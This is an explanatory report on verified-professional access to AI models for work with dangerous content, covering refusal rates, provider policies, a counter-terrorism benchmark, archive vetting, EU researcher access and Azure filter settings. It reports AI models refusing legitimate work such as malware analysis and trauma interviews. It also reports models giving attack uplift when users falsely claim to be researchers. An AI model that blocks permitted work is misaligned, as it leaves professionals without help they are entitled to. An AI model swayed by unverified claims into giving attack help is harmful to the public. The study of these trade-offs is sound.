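# Giving Verified Professionals Different Access to AI Models for Work with Dangerous Content

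## Who needs to process dangerous content, and what stands in the way

Large AI models such as OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini decline many requests that touch on violence, terrorism, hacking, self-harm or the sexual abuse of children. Their developers train them to refuse and add filters around them. These are *safeguards*, a term that covers anything that stops or limits a harmful use of a model, including clauses in a contract. Most people lose little from these refusals, but some professions work with this material every day, and a model that refuses to handle it is close to useless to them. Providers and lawmakers have tried several remedies: filters that customers can make less strict, laws that protect particular testers from prosecution, contracts that let outsiders attack a model, and *verified access*, in which a provider checks the identity and work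 of a person or organization and then gives them weaker safeguards or a more capable model.

### Five kinds of work

A content moderator at a social network has to decide whether a post that may be a death threat breaks the network's rules. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) formalizes this task as giving a model an instruction, a policy P and a piece of content C, and having it estimate the probability that C violates P. The moderator has to paste in the post itself as C, because the difference between a threat and a joke among friends lies in the wording.

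An extremism researcher has a recruitment text in an unfamiliar language and wants it translated to learn who the group is trying to recruit and what it promises them.

A forensic examiner may need to find the forty messages that concern a crime among tens of thousands on a seized phone. Chat logs, emails and browsing histories come in volumes that can overwhelm older methods, according to *Digital Forensics in the Age of Large Language Models* (2025). Sometimes the phone also holds child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which creates a legal problem for the examiner because creating or possessing it is a crime in most countries.

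A threat analyst has malware from their employer's network and asks an AI model how the malware survives a restart, what it steals and how to remove it. An attacker hoping to copy the malware would ask the first two questions in the same words.

The last of the five is a clinician transcribing a session in which a patient discloses abuse. The record has to keep the patient's own words, and those words set off filters. Advice on Microsoft Learn, the company's help site, is to send Microsoft examples of the "clinically-required phrases" its filter blocks. In *Why is my sensitive content getting blocked?*, a help page for a clinical AI assistant, Spencer describes refusals and cut-off answers when clinicians draft reports on child protection or sexual misconduct. The page has no figures, so it shows that the problem exists but little about its size.

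### Analyzing and producing

In all five jobs, the user supplies dangerous material that already exists, and the model only has to label, translate, sort, explain or transcribe it. Producing dangerous content means writing something new, such as a threat, a recruitment text or working malware. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) illustrates the difference with two requests that a model should answer: judging the sentiment of "How to kill a person?" and translating "How do you synthesise chlorine gas at home?" into French.

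Those examples are easy because the text is only a question. Translating a working recipe for chlorine gas produces a second working recipe. The paper leaves rephrasing off its list of legitimate tasks, since a rephrased harmful instruction can still be harmful. Editing is doubtful for the same reason. In the experiments for *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), models sometimes refused to edit posts that contained hate speech, and it is hard to call that a mistake when the edit would produce a new, better-written hateful post. Similarly, a full analysis of how malware hides from antivirus software partly teaches readers how to write it. Such work is *dual-use*, meaning that it can serve both protective and harmful purposes.

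OpenAI included a version of the distinction in its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 text allowed a model to transform restricted or sensitive material that a user had supplied. The exception was sexual content involving minors, which the model was to refuse even if the user had supplied it. OpenAI has since revised the document, so the old rule is evidence of how the company has thought about the distinction but may not match the current wording.

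### What the usage policies forbid

The published rules for customers also mostly prohibit producing dangerous content. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids people to "create or distribute malware" or to "incite, facilitate, or promote violent extremism". Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans "generating or distributing" content that facilitates terrorism, self-harm or malware. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) restrict the purposes for which customers may use its services, ruling out threats, terrorism and malicious cyber activity. An analyst reading malware or a researcher translating an extremist pamphlet does none of these things. Anthropic's rules on computer systems also explicitly allow security research authorized by the system's owner.

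The forensic examiner is worse off, because it is unclear whether Anthropic's policy allows its models to sort the messages on a seized phone. The policy prohibits using the models to make or suggest decisions about whom to investigate, charge or arrest. It also prohibits tracking a person's communications without consent, including through "analysis of previously collected data", and monitoring in law enforcement investigations. But the same section permits "legal research and analysis by law enforcement agencies". A careful laboratory would want a written answer before starting. OpenAI instead requires its own review and approval for any law enforcement purpose.

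Under Anthropic's policy, a moderator may classify posts for a social network but may not identify content for a government to censor. Google's child safety clause covers generating content that "relates to" child sexual abuse, while the clauses next to it use the narrower word "facilitates". Read literally, the clause covers the clinician's transcript. Google allows itself exceptions on educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds, or where the public benefit is large enough, so it presumably wouldn't enforce the literal reading, but the clinician still depends on its discretion.

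For most of the five, then, the written policy is a minor obstacle. The filters are less precise, and Anthropic acknowledges that a real-time block "does not by itself indicate a violation". For example, *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which tests how models handle harmful requests in English and Somali, used a Claude model to sort 800 pairs of prompts and answers by whether the answer was a refusal, a purely analytical task. Claude's safety layer blocked 34 of the pairs. A person labeled those 34 by hand and found that only three answers gave substantive help with the harmful request.

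Guardrails can also get in the way of research with small models. Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, asked two Llama models, with one and eight billion parameters, to list the themes in interviews with 21 Black men who had survived gun violence. The prompts told the models to act as an anthropologist studying survivors' experiences, but the researchers found that guardrails still caused "substantial narrative erasure", meaning that parts of the men's accounts were left out of the analysis. The team chose small models because a university could run them cheaply on its own servers, so the result is weak evidence about the best current systems. It still matters for clinicians, because the need for confidentiality pushes them toward similar small, local models.

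Part of the difficulty is that content moderation models still struggle to distinguish using a word from mentioning it, as *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) notes, citing earlier research. They sometimes mislabel counterspeech, meaning posts that quote hatred to answer it.

### The layers a request meets

A request passes through several safeguards in a provider's system, roughly in the following order, though some run at the same time.

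1. The account comes first. The user accepts the usage policy, and the provider decides which models and settings the account gets. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe Google DeepMind's version, in which the company can keep models with dangerous capabilities for vetted groups and uses.
2. Automated checks then look at the request. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) lists blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. A *classifier*, a separate model that reads requests or answers, blocks or flags those in a forbidden category.
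3. The main model may refuse because its training taught it to. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company reports that its GPT-6 Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests (prompts built to get around refusals), against 59% for its predecessor.
4. A classifier may read the answer as well, and stop it before the user sees it.
5. Monitoring continues afterward. For its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI runs automated systems that look across conversations for unsafe patterns that no single moment would reveal.
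6. Enforcement comes last. Anthropic may warn a user, slow the account down, suspend it or close it. Google combines automated detection with human review, restricts accounts after repeated violations and offers an appeal.

Refusals often look the same to users whichever layer caused them, and people tend to blame the model, sometimes wrongly. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model very rarely refused harmless prompts on topics such as user wellbeing and bias. Independent testers got different results in other subjects. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Vals AI recorded nearly 100% refusals on biology and cybersecurity questions, and another firm, Artificial Analysis, found that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, took over on about 8% of its tasks. These findings don't strictly conflict with Anthropic's, since the subjects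 differ. But the system around Fable 5 makes the handovers to another model, which points to the classifiers as the cause. Anthropic has since changed those safeguards.

The distinction matters because each kind of special access changes different layers:

| Arrangement | What it changes | What usually remains |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable filters | Classifiers on requests and answers | Trained refusals, monitoring, contract terms |
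| Verified access with *reduced refusals* (the provider's system answers more dual-use requests) | Classifiers, and in some cases the trained refusal or the choice of model | Monitoring, contract terms |
| *Zero data retention* (the provider keeps no prompts or answers) | Monitoring after the event | Classifiers, trained refusals |
| *Red-team agreement* (a contract to attack or test a model) or *safe harbor* (a promise not to ban or sue good-faith researchers) | Contract terms and enforcement | Most technical layers, unless the contract lifts them |
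| Statutory defence | The user's criminal liability | Every layer the provider runs |
| *Open-weight model* (anyone can download and run it) | Removes every layer the provider operates | The trained refusal, until someone trains it away |

A clinician whose transcript trips a classifier gains nothing from a safe harbor, and a statutory defence does not make a model answer.

### False refusal and harmful compliance

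Safeguards fail in two ways. A *false refusal* is a refusal or block that stops legitimate work. *Harmful compliance* is help the model gives to someone who uses it to do harm, or who plainly means to.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse legitimate requests from cyber defenders. Its 2,390 prompts came from a national competition in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. Counting vague, generic answers as refusals, three models refused 12.2% of the requests overall, 34.3% in malware analysis, and none in log analysis, where the vocabulary sounds less dangerous. The models date from 2024, so current rates may be quite different. The pattern across tasks is more likely to have lasted, because it follows from how closely a defender's questions resemble an attacker's.

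Providers now report unsafe responses and false refusals together. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than earlier models while refusing fewer harmless ones. Anthropic published similar results for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. However, OpenAI ran its main safety tests with the system-level safeguards switched off, so the results leave out any false refusals caused by classifiers. The company warned separately that the extra checks on Astra could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity.

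A classifier scores each request for how likely it is to be harmful, and the provider picks the score at which to block. With a given classifier, the provider can block more attackers only by lowering this cutoff, which also blocks more legitimate analysts. When an analyst and an attacker type the same sentence, no cutoff separates them, so the provider needs information from outside the text.

Knowing who is asking can help a provider decide whether to answer a dangerous question. Let p be the share of people asking who would misuse the answer, B the good done by answering an honest person, and H the harm done by answering a dishonest one. H should count only harm from *uplift*, the help an answer gives beyond what an ordinary search would turn up. Answering does more good than harm when (1 − p)B > pH. Suppose H is 500 times B. Then the provider should answer only if p is below about 0.2%,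 so it should refuse members of the public if one in a hundred would misuse the answer, but answer verified analysts if only one in ten thousand would. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the case for verified access. A stronger model raises H, so the group has to be more trustworthy to justify the same openness.

### What a provider can check

Providers can't observe p, so they have to estimate it from a person's identity, their employer, the purpose of their work and their conduct over time. When OpenAI considers exceptions to its usage policies, for example, it reviews the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards around it and the partner's commitments to comply. Turning such criteria into a procedure is harder. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal to give cyber defenders better access to AI than attackers get, sorts users into tiers but leaves the specific know-your-customer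 criteria for later research.

Identity is the easiest to establish, and it mainly gives the provider someone to hold responsible. Knowing the person's employer adds a reason for the work and perhaps a supervisor, but this information becomes outdated when the person changes jobs. Purpose is closer to what the provider wants to know, but the provider needs stronger evidence than a *stated purpose*, an unchecked reason typed into the prompt, because attackers type those too. In the competition data, the models refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned authorization and 11.6% of those that didn't, so mentioning it, if anything, counted against the defenders.

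Conduct is the only one of the four that keeps producing evidence after the provider has granted access. OpenAI applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts it assesses as higher risk, and Shah and colleagues suggest restricting users who often trigger safety monitors. But a moderator who pastes in threats all day, or an analyst who submits malware, will trigger monitors constantly just by doing the job. The provider also sees conduct only after the model has answered, and under zero data retention it may have little record to examine. A clean record also doesn't help in an *account takeover*, when somebody else gets hold of a legitimate customer's login or key.

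Three of the four checks assess the person or the job at the time of admission. Each of these arrangements depends on whether this information is enough to predict how the person will later use the access.

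## Extremism researchers and the claim "I am a researcher"

A person who studies terrorist groups can usually only tell an AI model that they are a researcher, and the model has to decide how to treat that claim. Tech Against Terrorism, a London-based nonprofit that helps technology companies deal with terrorist activity on their services, tested how models respond when the claim accompanies a harmful request. The main results are in its *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), the July press release for its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark.

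### How the benchmark worked

The pilot covered 27 models. Of these, 23 were open-weight and four were closed, meaning users can reach them only through the developer's own service. The models came from American, Chinese, French, Canadian and Emirati developers and ranged from small ones with seven billion parameters to large flagships. Two of the open-weight models were copies that third parties had stripped of their safety training, a process called *abliteration*. Tech Against Terrorism included them as a worst case.

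The organization listed about 150 ways to misuse AI for terrorism and tested 26 of them. Each test was one question, in English, and one answer. The testers didn't argue with refusals, work up to the request over several turns or try a jailbreak. They framed requests in three ways: the user said they wanted to cause harm, gave no reason, or claimed to be a researcher.

Graders assessed whether the model complied and whether its answer gave uplift. To judge uplift, Tech Against Terrorism had an AI agent run the equivalent web searches, gathered what a competent person could have found in a similar time, and graded how much more the model's answer provided. Answers that were confident but nonsensical counted as no uplift.

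This produced nearly 2,500 graded responses across all the models. The press release calls them almost 2,500 prompts, which makes the test sound bigger than it was. Spread evenly, that is about 92 responses per model, or three to four for each kind of misuse. This is plenty for an overall average but very little for judging how one model handles one topic.

### What the models did

The models refused outright in 57% of cases. In another 15%, they gave what Tech Against Terrorism calls hedged compliance, opening with a refusal or a warning and then supplying the content. About a third of all responses gave usable uplift. If none of the outright refusals did, roughly three quarters of the other responses gave usable uplift.

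Refusals depended heavily on the topic. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons or acquiring firearms. They complied with roughly two thirds of requests about operational security, meaning how a group avoids detection. Developers seem to have trained their models on the questions they expected terrorists to ask, most obviously how to make a bomb.

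Compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the stated purpose changed from causing harm to doing research and the technical content stayed the same. The comparison is with users who say they want to hurt people, which few real attackers would do, so the difference may not measure how much lying about being a researcher helps an attacker. A model that was unaffected by the word "researcher" but refused anyone who admitted harmful intent would also show a gap. The requests that gave no reason could show whether claiming to be a researcher raised compliance or admitting harmful intent lowered it, but the press release has no figure for them.

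If the three framings were equally common, and "compliance" means anything short of a full refusal, the overall rate of 43% implies that models complied with about 70% of the requests that gave no reason. In that case, claiming to be a researcher worked less well than giving no reason. This estimate is rough, and the assumption about what counts as compliance may well be wrong, so it is mainly a reason to want the missing figure. The result would fit the data from the student cyber defense competition, though, where models refused more often when a prompt mentioned authorization.

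Whichever explanation is right, the claim is easy to make, and a user whose first attempt fails can add it to the second. Its value as evidence depends on how many attackers make it. Suppose that one in 1,000 people asking a sensitive question means harm, and that half of the honest ones mention research. If only one attacker in 20 mentions it, about one in 10,000 self-described researchers is an attacker, and the claim is quite good evidence of honesty. If every attacker mentions it, the share rises to about one in 500, which makes self-described researchers twice as risky as the average person asking. These numbers are invented, but real attackers do make false professional claims. A model that gives more help to people who make such claims encourages more attackers to make them.

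### What the benchmark cannot show

Every prompt in the benchmark was harmful, so every refusal counted as a success, and a model that refused to discuss terrorism at all would have ranked first. Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, but the results don't show whether either model distinguishes well between attackers and researchers or is simply reluctant to discuss the subject.

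The benchmark's requests also have little in common with an extremism researcher's normal work, which is mostly translating and sorting existing texts. They were for help preparing an attack, which a real researcher seldom needs and which a provider might reasonably refuse even to a well-credentialed professor. A developer could therefore fix every failure that Tech Against Terrorism found without making the model less useful for research. The developer could also fix them crudely, by making the model refuse any request that mentions a terrorist group, and the model would score just as well.

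*Closing the Gap* (Heath, 2026) describes two earlier academic tests: a 2024 West Point study that analyzed 2,250 terrorism-related requests across five platforms, and a 2025 benchmark called XGuard with 3,840 prompts. Both also measured how often safeguards failed to stop harmful requests, but not how often they blocked legitimate research. A fairer test would pair each attack-planning question with a research task on the same material and report both kinds of error. Without such a test, nobody can say whether extremism researchers are refused as often as cyber defenders were in malware analysis.

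Pooling the 27 models also makes the results harder to interpret. The two stripped models complied with 89% and 100% of requests, which lowers the average refusal rate. If each model answered the same number of prompts, excluding those two would raise the rate of full refusals modestly, from 57% to about 61%. A more serious problem is that 85% of the models are open-weight, so the averages are a poor guide to the four closed models, whose developers are best placed to offer verified access. The 42% figure could mean that all the models were moderately susceptible, or that some never changed their responses and others complied almost every time. A provider deciding how to treat researchers would need to know how its own model behaved.

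Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a conservative floor. That is right as a measure of what a persistent attacker could get, since several turns of conversation would presumably extract more than a single question. But access controls on a closed model offer limited protection, because an attacker can use one of the models stripped of their safeguards instead.

### Terrorism in the laboratories' risk frameworks

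Large AI developers publish frameworks that list the catastrophic risks they test for and the precautions each risk triggers. Heath compared OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework as they stood in August 2026. None treated terrorism and violent extremism as a separate risk area. OpenAI's framework mentioned terrorists only as people who might seek chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

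The companies also address extremism outside their usage policies. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, the safety document that accompanied the model, listed extremism as a category of disallowed content, and Anthropic reported extremism as a red-teaming scenario for Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Heath found no similar language in the card for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic defined extremism in their cards, so a researcher has to guess whether the category includes a request for a close reading of a white-power manifesto.

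Governments have mostly made the same choice. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models names four systemic risks (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation), and the UK AI Security Institute tests for criminal misuse without singling out terrorism. A bill in the US Congress would require an assessment of terrorists' use of AI every year for six years but impose no duties on developers.

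There is a reasonable case for leaving terrorism out of the frameworks, since they deal with the largest harms and already cover a terrorist with a nerve agent under chemical weapons. Some terrorism scholars also think that terrorists' use of AI is still experimental and that the danger is overstated. But Tech Against Terrorism has logged over 30 publicly known cases of terrorist, extremist or mass violence in which someone got practical help from an AI tool, and it links them to more than 70 deaths. These cases show that attackers use the tools, but not how many of the attacks would have failed or never happened without them. Most of the cases would fall below the threshold of a framework written for mass catastrophe. Both critics also have an interest in the answer. Tech Against Terrorism offers to help developers build its categories into their testing, and Heath runs a startup that works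 on red-teaming and consults for OpenAI and Anthropic.

The omission matters to researchers for a more practical reason. Once a company names a risk, it tends to write down which requests are dangerous, build classifiers for them, and then hear complaints from the professionals those classifiers block. This happened in cybersecurity, and OpenAI and Anthropic now both have verification programs for cyber defenders. Neither company appears to have an equivalent for extremism research. A provider that wanted to create one would have to decide who counts as an extremism researcher, as archives and regulators have already had to do.

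### How Jihadology checks its readers

Researchers on jihadist groups depend on material that platforms delete. EU rules, for example, require platforms to remove terrorist content within an hour of an alert from the authorities. This is sensible for the public, but it can leave historians with nothing to cite. Private archives preserve this material. Aaron Zelin founded and runs the best-known one, Jihadology, which had more than 13,000 articles and about 750 gigabytes of video by 2019. Zelin's *The Case of Jihadology and the Securitization of Academia* (2021) discusses why researchers need such a site and how governments and technology companies have viewed it.

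For years anyone could open the Jihadology archive, including the people it documented. *How Jihadist Groups exploit Western researchers to promote their theology*, a 2019 critique on the site Online Jihad, argued that jihadist groups shared videos and texts through Jihadology, and that sympathizers recommended it because nothing there got taken down.

Too little access also causes problems. Winter (2019) warned in *Researching Jihadist Propaganda* that when very few researchers see the material, they can, intentionally or not, show everyone else only the parts they find important. Nobody outside the group can tell what they left out. Deleting the archive, or closing it to all but a handful of insiders, would have made this problem worse.

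Under a compromise introduced in April 2019, Zelin could put Jihadology's most sensitive items behind a login, while the site's analysis stayed open to everyone. According to Tech Against Terrorism's *Launching an updated version of Jihadology to limit terrorist exploitation* (2019), the nonprofit spent a year rebuilding the site to make this possible. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, a coalition founded by Twitter, Microsoft, Facebook and YouTube, sponsored the work.

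A visitor without an account now sees only the title and date of a locked entry and must register with an email address to read it. According to Jihadology's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the system automatically accepts addresses from approved domains, such as .edu, .gov, .mil and un.org. Everyone else has to give a reason, and Jihadology decides case by case. Jihadology's *Register* page describes the same two routes. Jihadology is the sole administrator and promised not to share registration data with Tech Against Terrorism, the technology companies' forum or any government, which matters to people who could get into trouble in their home countries for reading this material.

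The automatic route is a weak security check. A working .edu address shows that the person can read mail at an American college, as any first-year student there can, but it reveals nothing about their research. One of the FAQ's answers also lists .org among the automatically accepted domains. If the system does accept all .org addresses, an attacker could qualify by buying one for a few dollars. The published rules include no later check on whether registered users still have the job or on what they do with the videos.

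Jihadology's email check may still be good enough for an archive. H in the earlier inequality is fairly small here, because a determined jihadist can probably find the same videos elsewhere, and the login mainly stops casual visitors and curious teenagers. An AI model with reduced refusals could produce new propaganda on request, in any language, so a provider that copied the email check would be relying on a safeguard designed for a much smaller risk.

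### Whom a whitelist leaves out

A list of approved institutions, or *whitelist*, favors established Western ones. The example domains on Jihadology's list show how this happens unintentionally. The .gov and .mil domains belong to the US government, and .edu is almost entirely American. The pattern "ac.xx" covers universities in Britain, Japan, India and Kenya. But universities in Nigeria and Pakistan, two countries with long experience of jihadist violence, generally use edu.ng and edu.pk, which match none of the examples. German and French universities use ordinary national addresses, so Western universities can be left out too.

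The full list is longer than the examples, and Jihadology admits that a comprehensive one would be "next to impossible" and invites organizations to ask for inclusion. Manual approval also reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the Nigerian lecturer has to write in, explain themselves and wait, while an American undergraduate gets in at once. The 2019 announcement lists journalists among the intended users, but a newspaper's email address typically ends in .com, so they too need manual approval unless the site has added their employer by name.

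A smaller archive has a person read every application instead of using a whitelist. The Jihadi Document Repository, run with the Norwegian defense research institute FFI, asks applicants to email their full name, institutional affiliation and research interests, according to its *About the repository*. The lecturer and the undergraduate face the same formal requirements. But each new user takes up staff time, and the decision depends on what the reviewer knows about the applicant's institution. A reviewer in Norway, for example, will recognize King's College London more easily than a small institute in Maiduguri.

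In an AI provider's case, the bias would also affect the research. The scholars most likely to need help with a Hausa sermon or a Pashto recruitment video often work for employers that an American company has never heard of. If the provider reduces refusals only for well-known universities, Winter's problem would recur, because a few approved institutions would decide what everyone else learns about these groups.

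### Vetted researchers under the EU Digital Services Act

European law has a much more demanding procedure. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, lets *vetted researchers* obtain internal data from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern systemic risks. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) gives the official list, which includes the spread of illegal content and harm to public security, so a study of terrorist recruitment should qualify.

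The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which took effect on October 29, 2025. The data it mentions include archives of moderated content and accounts. In principle, an extremism researcher could ask a platform for the terrorist posts it has deleted, instead of relying on what a private archive saved.

A regulator decides which researchers get access, not the platform or the researcher's university. Each EU country has a regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator, and the final decision belongs to the one in the country where the platform has its main EU establishment. For most of the large platforms, that is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. A researcher in Utrecht may apply through the Dutch regulator, but its assessment is only an opinion for the Irish regulator to consider.

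The regulator has 80 working days to decide, and can extend this if it gives reasons. If it approves, it sends the platform a *reasoned request*, a formal demand that specifies the data, the conditions of access and the start and end dates. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, but only if it doesn't have the data or if handing it over would seriously endanger security or confidential information. Commercial interests alone don't justify a refusal. A platform that still disagrees can ask for mediation at its own expense, but the regulator may decline to take part.

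*Article 40 DSA* (2025), by the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, lists seven conditions that researchers must meet. One of the first applications shows how strictly the regulator reads them. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their team's request to study how paid political content spread on TikTok during Romania's 2024 presidential election. The team, two computer scientists and a lawyer from two Dutch universities, applied on the day the portal opened. Two of the three had taken part in a pilot of the procedure. In February 2026 the regulator rejected their application on five of the seven conditions.

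| Condition | Evidence the 2025 rules ask for | Result for Goanta and Iamnitchi |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliation with a research organization | Confirmation, such as an employment contract | Failed |
| Independence from commercial interests | A declaration covering the specific project | Failed |
| Disclosure of funding | Funder, amount, nature and duration | Not among the failures |
| Ability to protect the data | Risks identified, with technical, legal and organizational measures | Failed |
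| Necessity and proportionality | Why the project needs these data for this period | Failed |
| Contribution to understanding systemic risk | A description of the planned research | Not among the failures |
| Free publication of results | A commitment from each researcher | Failed |

The regulator apparently accepted the purpose of the research, which is what an AI provider would most like to verify. The applicants failed largely for lack of proof. Both worked full time at universities, but they couldn't establish this because they had submitted documents in a language other than English or Irish, the only two the Irish regulator accepts for applications and supporting documents.

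Goanta and Iamnitchi conclude that they had treated a legal procedure like a grant application, and they advise future applicants to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. That is probably good advice, but it indirectly brings back the whitelist's bias. Article 40 has no list of favored universities, and civil society organizations can qualify if they do scientific research as part of a public-interest mission. But if two Dutch universities couldn't assemble the paperwork, a three-person institute has little chance. Freelance researchers and most journalists can't get vetted status at all and are limited to publicly accessible data, which they request directly from the platform.

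Few people have got through the process so far. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators across the EU had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026, and were assessing them. *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* (2026), a client note from the Irish law firm Matheson, says that the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, had not yet sent a platform any request for data. Some delay is reasonable, since the procedure is new and the Irish regulator only published its guidance for applicants in February. Still, 49 applications in almost seven months is tiny compared with the number of customers a large AI company has, and a researcher who needs a pamphlet translated this week can't wait 80 working days.

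### What carries over to AI models

None of the seven conditions concerns whether the applicant sympathizes with the people they study. Article 40 is mainly meant to prevent careless handling of personal data and to keep out companies posing as scholars, so its conditions cover security and independence. An AI provider worries that a user will turn the model's answers into an attack or a recruitment campaign. A well-funded university employee with an excellent data protection plan could still do that, and the procedure would be unlikely to detect it.

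The limits on approved researchers look more useful. Vetting covers a single project. According to Coimisiún na Meán, researchers can't reuse the data for another study or show them to colleagues outside the approved team or to the resulting paper's reviewers. They must apply again to add a team member or get more time. The regulator can also end access if a researcher stops meeting the conditions. These limits address a weakness of checking someone's employer once and then relying on the result for years.

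A provider could do something similar by approving a named team to translate and classify a described collection of extremist texts for six months, while keeping its ordinary refusals for everything else. A request for bomb-making instructions would stand out because the project doesn't need them. But the provider would have to monitor use to catch such a request, and some researchers would dislike an American company keeping a record of every extremist text they read. Jihadology could promise not to share its registration data partly because it collected so little.

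For the most sensitive data, the EU rules allow the regulator to require a *secure processing environment*, a closed computer system where researchers can analyze data but not remove it. Each person has an individual login, and the operator logs who opens what. Extremism researchers working in one couldn't send deleted posts to a commercial chatbot for translation, because that would remove the data from the system. They would need a model that runs inside it, most likely an open-weight one, and the providers of Claude and ChatGPT would have no say in what that model refuses.

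Article 40 may soon apply more directly to AI companies. In *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research*, Bruns (2026) reports from a September conference talk that the EU had newly designated ChatGPT as a search engine under the Act. If so, vetted researchers could ask OpenAI for data about the service, though not for a version with weaker safeguards. The Act's list of systemic risks includes effects on freedom of expression and information, so a researcher could try to obtain records of how ChatGPT handles questions about extremist groups and count how many of the people it refused were doing legitimate work.

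## Content moderators, adjustable filters and downloadable moderation models

Content moderators' employers usually build a system that sends each post to an AI model, along with the social network's rules, and gets back a label. Moderators seldom type questions into a chatbot themselves, so the employer has to arrange access. The employer can rent a general model through a cloud company and loosen the filters around it, or download a model made for moderation and run it on its own computers.

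### One post and four settings

Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, sells access to models from OpenAI and other developers and applies filters it calls guardrails. According to Microsoft, classifiers check text and images for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and rate the severity of each as safe, low, medium or high. The filter acts on everything at or above a threshold that the customer chooses. The default threshold is medium for both prompts and answers.

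Microsoft's example of medium-severity hate includes the sentence "Old people should not be hired to work, especially with computers." If a moderation system sends a post with this sentence to a model to check whether it breaks a network's rule against discrimination, the filter blocks the request at the default setting and the moderator gets no label. If the customer raises the threshold to high, the post reaches the model.

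| Threshold | "You are so stupid" (low) | The post about old people (medium) | A call to wipe out an ethnic group (high) | Who can choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Every customer |
| Medium (default) | Reaches the model | Blocked | Blocked | Every customer |
| High | Reaches the model | Reaches the model | Blocked | Every customer |
| Off | Reaches the model | Reaches the model | Reaches the model | Approved customers only |

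Microsoft's documentation reverses the labels, calling the low setting "least restrictive" and the high one "most restrictive". The output threshold needs raising too, because the filter can block an answer that quotes the post to explain the post's label.

Changing the filter setting from medium to high helps a moderator a lot. Microsoft's definitions rate Holocaust denial as medium-severity hate and neutral historical references to the Holocaust as medium-severity violence. If the classifiers follow those definitions, the default medium setting blocks both a denier's post and a museum's memorial post. At the high setting, both posts reach the model, and a good model should easily tell them apart.

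The high setting still blocks terrorist propaganda, recruitment and attack plans, which are the posts a network most urgently needs to find. A moderation system can treat the block as a crude label and pass the post to a person. That is workable, but it exposes human moderators to the worst material, which automation was supposed to prevent.

Microsoft also lets customers set a control to annotate content instead of blocking it, so that they get the content's category and severity along with the model's answer. This would suit moderators well, because they could use the filter's rating as a second opinion. But annotating high-severity posts without blocking them presumably counts as partly turning off the guardrail, which needs approval.

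Two problems remain at any setting. Microsoft trained and tested the text classifiers in only eight languages and warns that accuracy may vary in others. The model behind the filter can still refuse requests because of its own training.

### Who gets to turn the filters off

Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn guardrails partly or fully off. Only customers who are managed by a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible program can apply, and they must also meet further requirements. Customers must apply separately to change *abuse monitoring*, the system that looks for misuse across their requests.

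Abuse monitoring could be a bigger worry for a moderation company than the filters. Microsoft scores each customer's traffic by how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the pattern looks intentional. A moderation system will score badly on the first two, since it submits hateful posts all day. An AI model usually reviews the flagged material, and a Microsoft employee may look at it if the model's confidence is too low. If Microsoft confirms abuse, it emails the customer, who can normally explain before losing access.

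Modified abuse monitoring removes the employee from this process. Like zero data retention, it is meant for customers whose data is too confidential for Microsoft's staff to read. Microsoft warns that it may make detection less accurate. This could hurt a moderation company, because a human reviewer is probably the most likely to recognize moderation work. Weaker monitoring also makes it harder to notice someone using a stolen key. A company that wants the filters off therefore has little reason to request this second change unless its contracts require it.

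Some rejected applicants have described their experience on Microsoft's public help forum. Bell (2026), in *Azure OpenAI API*, describes a startup whose work involved sensitive discussions. The startup had already set its filter to block only high-severity content, but even after redactions the filter still blocked a prompt in which Bell could find nothing high-risk. Microsoft rejected the startup's application to modify the guardrails because it was "Unmanaged". Microsoft also said it wasn't accepting applications for managed status at the time, so the startup couldn't become eligible that way.

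Hussein (2025), in *Managed customers*, reported the same one-word reason. Hussein's company was in Microsoft's startup program and thought it had an account manager. It wanted to remove the filter because answers took about 50 seconds to begin, not because it worked with dangerous content. A third applicant, nonplasmic (2025), in *Modified Content Filtering form rejected*, complained that the filters were too strict. A volunteer on the forum suggested reapplying with more detail about the intended use.

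One startup needed to process sensitive material and another wanted faster answers, but Microsoft gave both the same reason for rejection. This suggests that Microsoft checks an applicant's commercial status first and considers its purpose only afterward, if at all. Forum complaints overrepresent failures, though, and these three can't show how many applications Microsoft approves.

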